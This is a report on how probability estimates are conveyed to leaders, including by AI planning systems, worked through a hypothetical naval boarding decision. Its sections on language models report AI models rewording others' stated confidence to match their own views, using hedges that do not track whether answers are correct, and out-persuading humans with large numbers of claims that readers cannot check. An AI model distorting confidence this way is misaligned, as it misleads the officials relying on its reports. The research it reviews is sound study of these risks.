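In 2018 Friedman and four colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the American geopolitical forecasting tournaments, rounded them into bands like those that intelligence analysts use, and scored them again. Accuracy consistently fell, and the loss did not come only from extreme forecasts or questions about the near future. The most accurate forecasters lost the most, because their small distinctions were informative. A naval staff with no forecasting record can't assume that its own distinctions are as informative.

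People also combine numbers in a predictable way. In eight studies by Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig, more than 7,000 people heard forecasts from several advisers. People usually stayed near 60% when two advisers each gave that figure, but when both said "likely", they more often concluded that the event was "very likely". A higher estimate is reasonable when advisers have independent evidence, but here the format alone changed the response. Suppose the planning system, a naval analyst and an allied service have all seen the same four-day-old photograph of the *Orsa*, and all say "likely". The prime minister could easily conclude that the event is almost certain, whereas hearing "65%" three times would probably leave her at 65%.

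*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that numbers can also be used in further calculations. The colonel can multiply an 80% chance of parts by a 90% chance of a clean boarding, but he has no rule for multiplying "likely" by "very likely". Dhami and colleagues cite evidence that analysts who combine such words resort to guesswork and become less accurate.

In experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, professionals who received numbers made more cautious choices, possibly because "65%" makes the other 35% obvious. The choices were hypothetical, but the result goes against officials' long-standing worry that an exact figure makes a leader reckless.

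### Ranges with two different meanings

A reader can mistake a bracketed range for the adviser's own estimate. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word and would be the same for any ship. The 55–74% from the navy's log describes how often ships like the *Orsa* have carried contraband. The prime minister's 75% threshold for boarding lies inside the first range but just above the second, so if she mistook the definition for the estimate, she would think the evidence might justify boarding.

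For this reason, Mandel and Irwin warn against recommending brackets. They add that an analyst's real range may not fit any band. An analyst who thinks the chance is 75–85% has to choose between "likely" and "very likely". They expect that most would pick the weaker term, because intelligence analysts' forecasts have been underconfident.

They prefer to drop the word and give only the adviser's own range. They tested something close to this with 1,202 people online, using NATO's probability scale. People understood the intended range better when they saw it, with or without the word, than when they saw only the word. This supports putting numbers on the slide, but it does not show that readers know what an adviser's range means. The prime minister still needs a single figure to compare with 75%, and 65% is a better choice than either end of the range. The range from the log also doesn't show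 how much the midnight drone flight might change the estimate.

### Shaded lines and other pictures

Intelligence staffs increasingly present their work on maps, charts and dashboards, where a darker or thicker line can stand for a higher probability. These visual formats appeal because people can take them in faster than sentences. Dhami and colleagues compared them with words in their Dutch study. Each participant saw three charts of 12 people linked to an insurgent group. In one, each link had a probability word printed on it. In the others, the links varied in darkness or thickness. Participants marked each person's likelihood of membership from 0 to 100%. Four links in each chart appeared twice to test whether participants answered consistently.

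| Result | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who read the scale in the expected direction | 98% | 81% | 93% |
| How closely answers followed the intended probability (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Same answer when a link appeared again | 84% | 63% | 54% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest answer | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |

Pictures did not solve disagreement. The gaps in the last row are all very large, and the differences between them could be due to chance. In the two rows above, words did better than thickness, but their lead over darkness was too small to be reliable.

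The scores in the second row overstate how well the pictures worked. About a fifth of participants took a darker line to mean a lower probability, but the researchers ignored direction when scoring the pictures because nobody had told participants which way to read the lines. A prime minister who read a shaded chart backwards would reach the opposite conclusion about the *Orsa*, so any such chart needs a key. A key might also improve the other results, but the study did not test this.

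The study also did not include numbers or the pictures doctors often use to explain risk, such as 100 small figures with 65 coloured in. It is not evidence for replacing "65%" with a shaded bar, and it does not show whether a picture beside the number would help.

### Objections to numbers

Most intelligence services still prefer words. Their most common reason is that a number suggests more rigour than the evidence supports, which was the complaint of Kent's "poets". The tournament results show that good forecasters can make finer distinctions than the official bands allow, so precise figures can be justified. But the objection is reasonable when nobody has checked the source's past estimates against outcomes, as the overconfidence of the officials Friedman studied showed.

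Those officials did little better when they used words instead of numbers. Vague wording hides this kind of error without reducing it. A record of past cases makes it possible to correct the error, and an honest margin around the figure shows the leader how far off it might still be. A hundred past cases are enough to support "about 65%" but not "65.3%".

Another objection is that leaders prefer words, as most of the senior Norwegian officers did, but preferences can change with use. Between 2004 and 2011 Alan Barnes had analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit put a score out of ten beside the word, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that his staff resisted at first, especially when it came to percentages, because these might look like scientific measurements. They grew used to the scores, and Barnes found that people paid more attention to the judgements. This is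 Barnes's own account of a practice he organised, and it describes analysts more than ministers. The same service's forecasts later proved very accurate, though nobody can say how much the numbers contributed.

An adviser can put a verbal label next to the number for a leader who prefers words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggests that this preference may also be strategic, since it is hard to blame anyone for a vague phrase. That would explain the third worry, that an adviser who says "20%" will be blamed if the event happens.

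According to the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people mostly associate "unlikely" with things that will not happen at all, so an adviser who uses the word will look wrong if the event occurs. In experiments by Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark, participants read a forecast that something was unlikely and then learned that it had happened. Forecasters who had used a number, whether a single figure or a range, lost less credibility than those who had used a word, or a word and a number.

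The last result counts against the bracketed format, which did so well for comprehension, and no study has settled which of the two results matters more to a head of government. The participants were also ordinary readers with no reason to dislike the forecaster, and an opposition party that can exploit a botched boarding will be less forgiving. Still, a colonel who wrote "65%" rather than "likely" can show that 35 in 100 such ships turn out to be innocent, and won't have to argue about what he meant.

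### How language models use and read the same words

All of this assumes that a person wrote "very likely" with a probability in mind. If the planning system drafted the slide, the phrase may mean something else.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 give percentages for 17 expressions of likelihood and compared them with the answers of 123 people in an online survey. The models matched people on "almost certain" and "about even" but differed significantly on most of the others, GPT-3.5 on 11 and GPT-4 on 12. For "likely", GPT-4's typical answer differed from people's by 15 percentage points. Both models' figures for "highly likely" also changed by 10 points when the researchers switched the prompts from English to Chinese.

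They also tested the opposite step, from evidence to words. For example, they gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens and asked it to choose a phrase for how likely the next was to be shorter than a certain height, a task an analyst could do by counting. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of their consistency tests but was far from perfect.

How a model interprets a speaker's expression of uncertainty can also depend on what the model has learned about the subject. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. Seven of the models were closer to the most common human answers than the average person was. The researchers then used claims that were plainly true or false.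 The answers should have depended only on the speaker's phrase, but six of the better models gave probabilities about 7 points lower on average when the claim was false. With 400 further claims, the gap was between 6 and 17 points for nearly all the models. People's answers shifted much less.

A model's own view of a claim can change how it reports someone else's confidence in that claim. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each stating that scientists thought something "probable". For the passage on human causes of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the one linking vaccines to autism, it wrote of a "possible link". Such changes may be welcome in a newsroom, but a model summarising an ally's report for a naval staff could strengthen or weaken the ally's judgement that missile parts are "probably" aboard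 a ship to match its own. An officer reading the summary would then count the ally's judgement and the model's as separate opinions.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how well a model's own phrases of uncertainty indicate whether its answers are correct. They told GPT-4o to answer science-quiz questions in natural prose, using phrases of uncertainty from a list, and noted which phrases appeared in right and wrong answers. They then gave each phrase a value from 0 to 1, choosing the values that best predicted whether an answer was correct. For comparison, they compiled people's interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier studies.

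| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

These values are not success rates. "Likely" has a value of 0, but GPT-4o was surely not wrong every time it used the word. The published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them. Three unrelated phrases, "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume", also share the same value, so some values may rest on few examples. The order of the phrases is more informative. In this test, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", which few readers would guess.

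Reading the phrases as a person would could be worse than ignoring them. When Duan and colleagues applied people's values to the phrases in GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that wrong answers tended to come with slightly more confident phrases than right ones. Fitting the values to the model raised the AUROC to about 0.6, which is still weak. The instruction to use phrases from a list may have produced hedges the model would not otherwise have written, and companies have since replaced most of the models in all three studies. The figures therefore can't be applied to a current planning system, but no one can assume that a newer system uses the words as people do.

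Directive 203 requires American analysts to use "very likely" for chances of 80–95%, but no such rule governs the phrase in a model's text. Suppose the navy's log shows that 39 of the 60 statements the planning system called "very likely" proved true. That is 65%, which is "likely" on both the American and British scales. If the colonel copies the system's phrase onto the slide, a prime minister who knows the American scale will take the chance to be at least 80%, and will board a ship that she would have let go if she had known the system's record.

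The staff can instruct the system to follow the official scale. This settles which word goes with which number and stops the model from using another scale, but it doesn't make the number more accurate. It is safer to ignore the system's phrase, ask it for the probability of a checkable statement, correct that figure from the log and only then look up the word. For the *Orsa*, that gives "about 65% (likely)". When a model summarises or translates someone else's assessment, the staff should copy the original phrase unchanged and note whose scale it comes from, since a paraphrase may mix in the model's opinion.

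## How people respond when a machine says how sure it is

The colonel's slide now reads "about 65% (likely)". The prime minister can understand that figure and still misuse it. She might order the boarding because a computer recommended it, or ignore the slide because the computer was wrong last month. Researchers use "over-reliance" for accepting wrong AI advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

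That definition suits exam questions, which have known answers, but the prime minister doesn't know what is in the *Orsa*'s crates. If she lets the ship go at 65%, as her 75% threshold requires, it will have been carrying missile parts about two times in three. For her, relying appropriately on the system means shifting her judgment as far as its record justifies, even though the outcome will often make that look like a mistake.

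### How accurate readers think the model is

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can tell how uncertain a model is. They recruited 301 Americans online and used answers from three language models, the newest of which was a small version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer with its ordinary explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the readers never saw.

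| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's internal probability | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models computed confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the models' text did little better than chance at telling them apart. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of that overestimate comes from the study's design. The study used questions spread across the models' range of confidence, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right. A reader who knew how such models usually perform would have expected a higher score.

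In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each step down in stated sureness lowered readers' belief in the answer. Readers also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with short explanations more than those with none, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests this is because readers find it hard to distinguish understanding an explanation from merely having read a fluent one.

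Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the hedge matched the model's internal probability, and found that readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They calculated this from answers already collected, so no participant had used a system whose hedges always matched its internal probability. All the hedges were in the first person, so the study can't show whether "it is uncertain" would have worked as well. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a review for the US Department of Energy, cite earlier research in which people's interpretation of "I am certain" depended on the speaker's expertise. It is unclear how much expertise readers attribute to a program that writes "I".

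Matching the model's hedges to its confidence gave people more accurate beliefs about its answers but didn't improve their final answers, because people who learned that an answer was doubtful had no better one to replace it with. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

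Experts have knowledge of their own to use alongside a machine's confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help with confidence scores improved diagnosis more than AI help without them. Dreslin and Baweja describe a system that flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree, and the experts who used it reviewed more of the contentious ones. In judging what is in the crates, the prime minister is closer to the online volunteers than to the doctors. The 65% can improve her decision if she has a threshold to compare it with, or if it prompts her to ask for the drone.

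### Whether people rely on the answer

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*) studied people's choices as well as their beliefs. They gave 135 bilingual people difficult geography questions and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. People chose either to rely on the model or to look the answer up. When the wording was strong, people relied on the model 66% of the time in English.

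The researchers had separately measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong on a standard set of exam questions, and they multiplied that rate by the rate at which people relied on such answers. For GPT-4o in English, 11% of strongly worded answers were wrong, so the chance that someone would rely on a wrong one was 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%. For a small Llama model, 38% were wrong and the chance was 25%. These results are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions. It is also reasonable to rely on an answer that is 89% likely to be right for a trivia question such as the capital of Kiribati. More seriously, the same strong words came with very different accuracy. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers would have met the prime minister's 75% threshold, but the Llama model's were right only 62% of the time. A reader who didn't know the models' records could not have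 told their answers apart.

People relied even more on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, than on strongly worded ones. Deleting a dubious "I am 85% confident" from the planning system's page may therefore increase trust in its recommendation to "board the ship." People also relied more on answers in Japanese than in English, whatever confidence or doubt the answers expressed, so a hedge may do less to make readers cautious when an ally translates the page.

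Numbers and certainty ratings have less consistent effects on behaviour. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The increase was at most 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, and it did not matter whether the AI explained its verdict, its uncertainty or nothing. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and that its effect varied substantially with the quality of the explanation. Both results are consistent with stated confidence changing how people feel about a choice more readily than it changes the choice.

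Feedback on whether the advice was right has a stronger effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial of one experiment. Those who got feedback after each trial adjusted their reliance to how good the advice was. Among those who got none, the model still changed the minds of 89% of unsure people and 44% of confident people by the end. Only people who were already very confident and saw that the model was consistently unhelpful stopped relying on it at more than a chance rate. Participants were slower to follow other people. A human adviser who gave helpful advice persuaded them less often than a model whose advice was mixed, so a naval analyst who disagrees with the planning system may be less persuasive than the system even when the analyst's advice is better.

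People can learn to correct a biased confidence figure in their heads. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's reported confidence and predicted whether its answer was right. Over repeated trials they learned to allow for an overconfident AI, an underconfident one and one whose high figures meant low accuracy. A prime minister may see three boardings a year, too few to learn this way, so her staff have to work out the correction from their log. A correction learned on easy cases may also not work on hard ones. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average and most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest.

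### Accepting the machine unchecked, or dismissing it after an error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, especially by accepting its output without checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people act on a wrong output, as when an officer boards an innocent ship because the system flagged it. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an officer lets a smuggler's ship pass unsearched because the system put the chance of smuggling at 20%.

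*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) uses two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles, which killed three people in 2003, to show how people can rely too much on automation. The missiles' automated tracking and identification systems failed, and the established practice was to rely on the automated settings. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A navy should therefore expect its officers to check a system less after it has performed well for a year.

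The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people choose their own judgement over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Distrust was not the only factor, because officers had also wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

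A single visible error can set off this dismissal. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. In the navy's log, 65 of 100 ships rated at 80% carried contraband. If the navy boards one more and finds irrigation pumps, the rate becomes 65 in 101, or 64%, so the prime minister's trust in the system should barely change. If she stops reading its estimates after that boarding, she is overreacting to a result that, based on the log, she should have expected 35 times in 100.

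Telling a leader in advance how likely an AI recommendation is to be wrong may help preserve her trust if it fails. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 study by Siegling in which users lost less trust after an AI's failure, and had a better sense of its limits, if the system had disclosed its uncertainty.

### Cadets, officers and analysts

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, and few tested military personnel. Horowitz and Kahn began with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which the researchers made right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answers.

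People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their chance of doing so reached 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the overconfidence of beginners who have learned just enough to think they understand a subject. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the chance of switching by less than two percentage points.

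In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| Easy rounds with an AI adviser | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all such rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, only rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
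| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all such rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing. The public sample hardly distinguished between extensively tested advisers and those still in testing. If officers respond to evidence of testing, a briefer has good reason to show them the log. The cadets were also more excited about AI than the public but, unlike the public, tended to disagree that it is more accurate than people.

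Kahn and colleagues read the last row as widespread algorithm aversion, but the figure is probably inflated. Each of the 702 members of the public had five easy rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four out of nine of these on average, or about 1,560 rounds in total. The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject. They accept that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

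The comparison between the two groups also has weaknesses. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become familiar. The public participants came from nine countries, while the cadets all studied at West Point. The researchers attribute the difference to West Point's training but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Identifying silhouettes for course credit is also very different from using a planning system as a colonel.

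Evidence on working analysts is thinner still. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow which suggest that American military respondents trust AI in principle but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. The surveys measured attitudes and don't show how officers act when an AI reports 85% confidence. Dreslin and Baweja proposed to interview analysts about how they use an AI's expressions of uncertainty, because nobody knew how they did, but the interviews had not begun as of July 2025.

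### When the machine argues well

The planning system's page also contains an argument for boarding, and language models are now very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know which kind of persuader they had.

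Ordinary online workers moved opinion 4.7 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching built around the AI that had beaten them, the gap narrowed to about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

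The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly detect falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to their sense that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

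The AI systems were more persuasive than the human persuaders, but not because they sounded more sure. They used fewer words of emphasis, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not shrink their advantage. A system that honestly reports 65% confidence could therefore still leave its reader much more than 65% confident after the three pages that follow.

How far a piece of evidence should move anyone depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true:

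new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if parts are aboard ÷ chance of it if they are not)

A probability of 65% is odds of 65 to 35. If an intercepted call is three times as likely when the *Orsa* carries missile parts as when it doesn't, it raises the odds to 195 to 35, or about 85%. If the system would have written an equally strong argument for a ship full of pumps, its argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 65%. Thirty-seven claims drawn from one photograph count as one piece of evidence. The argument does carry information if the system writes strong arguments mainly when the evidence is strong, but only the log can show whether it does.

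The researchers had instructed their AI systems to persuade, which a navy would not do deliberately. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. By then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This would reassure a government worried about slow changes in public opinion, but it doesn't protect a leader who decides within two hours of reading the page.

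### From paid volunteers to a prime minister

None of these experiments tested a head of government or a minister. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is often a good proxy for elites, but their argument is about aircraft identification, which they describe as work for fairly junior military staff, not people in the White House. The table shows how much each conclusion depends on assuming that the findings also apply to the prime minister or her staff.

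| Conclusion | People tested | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| She can't tell a right page from a wrong one by reading it | Online volunteers, exam and trivia questions | Little, because she knows no more about the crates than they knew about the questions |
| A long explanation will raise her belief | The same volunteers | A good deal, because she can ask the colonel what the explanation rests on |
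| A bare recommendation wins more trust than a hedged one | Bilingual volunteers, geography questions | Nearly everything, because they risked nothing by trusting it |
| Training makes officers less likely to accept wrong advice | Cadets, aircraft silhouettes | Nearly everything, for officers with years of service and harder questions |
| An AI can argue a reader into a view | Online volunteers, British policy | Much for her, less for the officer who types questions to the system |

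The last row suggests that the system is most likely to persuade the planning officer, who may have spent an hour exchanging messages with it, much as Hackenburg's participants did. The prime minister gets a slide from a colonel she knows. If the system persuades the officer, its argument reaches her as the staff's own opinion. Her advisers protect her only if some of them formed a view before reading the page.

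Other differences could make a leader less trusting of AI. Horowitz and Kahn note that research on algorithm aversion finds people more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence discounted AI advice they should have accepted. Politicians who have won elections on their judgement may do the same, though nobody has measured it.

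Fear of criticism from rivals could push her to follow the system's recommendation or to reject it. If sailors die boarding a ship full of pumps, the opposition will ask why she let a computer decide. If missiles land after she let the *Orsa* go, it will ask why she ignored a system that had recommended boarding with 85% confidence. Volunteers answering trivia questions face neither accusation, and no experiment so far shows which one a prime minister would fear more.

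## Preparing the briefing and checking what the leader understood

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public study of how to brief leaders on intelligence that AI has helped to produce. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, carried it out for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, whose staff write assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Over seven months, the researchers questioned 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. In January 2024, they also ran an exercise for 16 senior British officials about the security of an election, in which some of the intelligence supposedly came from an AI system. The exercise put these officials closer to the prime minister's position than any volunteer judging aircraft silhouettes.

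### What the officials trusted

The AI system in the exercise was an imaginary but technically plausible classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The researchers made up its results.

The officials scrutinized these results much more than they usually scrutinize other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could follow, and they asked for confirmation from sources a person could interpret. They trusted AI more to notice that something had happened than to work out why. They considered an AI finding a good reason to start an investigation, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. In the *Orsa* case, they would probably have let the planning system send a drone but not a boarding party.

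The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority wanted to know how the system had performed before, who had evaluated it and how its makers had trained it. Another participant said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to decide. Those with expertise led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. The group thought it was essential to have a technical expert in the room.

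The evidence comes from 16 people and one scenario, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that officials may behave differently when researchers are watching. They also recorded what made officials comfortable, which doesn't show whether the officials understood the odds. Steyvers and colleagues found that an explanation could make their online volunteers comfortable without making them better at spotting a wrong answer. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less reassurance as AI became familiar, but that could happen whether or not the systems were reliable.

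### From technical measures to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose that staff simplify the technical information in stages, so that the leader receives only a judgement in familiar terms. They call this dimensionality reduction. The table shows this method applied to the *Orsa*, using the navy's log of 300 searched ships.

| Stage | What the staff work with | For the *Orsa* |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the system | Error rates, precision and recall, the origin of the model and its training data | Precision 65% and recall 50% for ships rated at 80% |
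| Summarising the tests | Accuracy and historic consistency | Right about 65 of 100 such ships, with similar results from month to month |
| Rating the system | One "statistical confidence" rating | Medium |
| Writing for the leader | A Probability Yardstick term and a confidence statement | "Likely", with moderate confidence |

Precision is the share of flagged ships that carried contraband. Recall is the share of ships carrying contraband that the system flagged. If the navy flags only the ships rated at 80%, it finds contraband on 65 of 100, which is half of the 130 ships in the log that carried some. If it also flags the ships rated at 50%, it catches 105 of the 130 (81%), but precision drops from 65% to about 53% (105 of 200). These figures cover only ships that somebody searched.

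Recall doesn't help a prime minister decide about one ship, so it makes sense to leave it out of the briefing. But the scheme from Hughes and colleagues has no rule for combining accuracy with consistency, so two analysts could give the same system different ratings. Neither accuracy nor consistency shows whether the system's figures are calibrated.

The single rating also affects both the probability word and the confidence statement, so the same fault can count twice. Staff have already used the log to lower the system's 80% to 65%. If the colonel then reports low confidence because the system tends to exaggerate, the prime minister may lower the 65% again in her head. Staff can avoid this by correcting the number from the log and using the confidence statement only for doubts the correction did not cover, such as the age of the photograph.

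### Layers, and an expert beforehand

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered briefing because the officials varied in how much they knew. Anyone should be able to understand the main assessment without technical training. Details of the system's performance and limits go into an annex, which leaders or their staff can request. One interviewee thought a report had gone wrong if it took any skill to interpret.

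They also suggest short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings where the decision depends on AI. The expert would explain the main limitations and give leaders time to think about the confidence ratings. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, which supports the prime minister's security council, would arrange these briefings with help from the government's chief scientific advisers. Leaders and their staff would also receive basic training.

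An optional session respects a leader's time, but the leaders who most need it may be the least inclined to attend. A confident minister can skip it and then dominate the meeting. If the decision is due at four in the morning, a ten-minute session at eleven is realistic only if the navy already has an expert on call who knows this system. The colonel should also have the expert speak to the whole group, because in the exercise the technically confident officials talked among themselves and the others could not follow.

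### What readers must be told about AI

Participants in the British study generally agreed that most finished papers need state only that staff used AI. If a tool only helped to check a source, even that could be a distraction, and one interviewee feared that detail about a tool might lead leaders to give the tool more weight. But leaders need to know when an error in an AI finding could invalidate the whole judgement. Hughes and colleagues asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to define this threshold and standardise the wording, and proposed a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems. It is not publicly clear whether the British government has adopted either proposal.

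American agencies have gone further, at least in their written rules. In December 2024 ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, on citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public, and that it covers both classification models and generative AI. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts must treat an AI tool as a source and give readers enough detail to judge it, such as the model version and the prompt or, for an image-recognition system, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold. A full assessment needs the most complete citations, while a daily press summary only has to identify each item's source. If a fast-changing source shaped the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. This probably applies to a language model's answers, because the same prompt may produce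 a different answer later.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that the director of national intelligence signed in January 2025, has a broader rule. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. They may omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods. Staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI finding. Agencies must also audit their systems periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance.

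The directive leaves gaps that matter for a case like the *Orsa*. ODNI did not define "substantially", and most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses unmodified. It binds only intelligence agencies, so a naval planning staff outside them could put a model's recommendation on a slide without any notice. The published copy is now on ODNI's archive site, and it is unclear whether a newer policy has replaced the directive. According to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), the office was working in March on new standards to speed up the use of AI.

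The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, routinely labels products that no person has checked as "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, its director at the time, said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know that no human hands had touched them (Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, June 2025). The label shows where a product came from, but not how often such products are right. It may lead a leader who distrusts computers to discard a good image, or lead another to trust a bad one more.

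The CIA had not settled the matter by 2026 either. According to The Cipher Brief, Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said analysts were still experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI output. The article's list of practical questions included how much confidence to attach to AI findings.

### Three ways to handle the model's own figure

If a colonel passed the planning system's figure to the prime minister without validating it, she would receive 80% for the *Orsa*'s cargo and board a ship that she should leave alone according to the navy's own log. Passing figures on unchanged does have advantages. Officials who can edit a figure can also hide it, and the prime minister can't ask about a figure she never saw. The system may also be a better judge than the officials, since most of those Friedman surveyed would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Passing the figure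 on is also fast. The Cipher Brief's article describes a scenario in which an ambassador questions an AI system during the half-hour before a meeting, with no briefer in between, but it assumes that the answer has been validated.

The second approach is to replace the model's figure with an analyst's judgement. McMahon's Harvard paper *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) proposes new wording for Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This gives the leader someone to question, who may also have knowledge that the system lacks.

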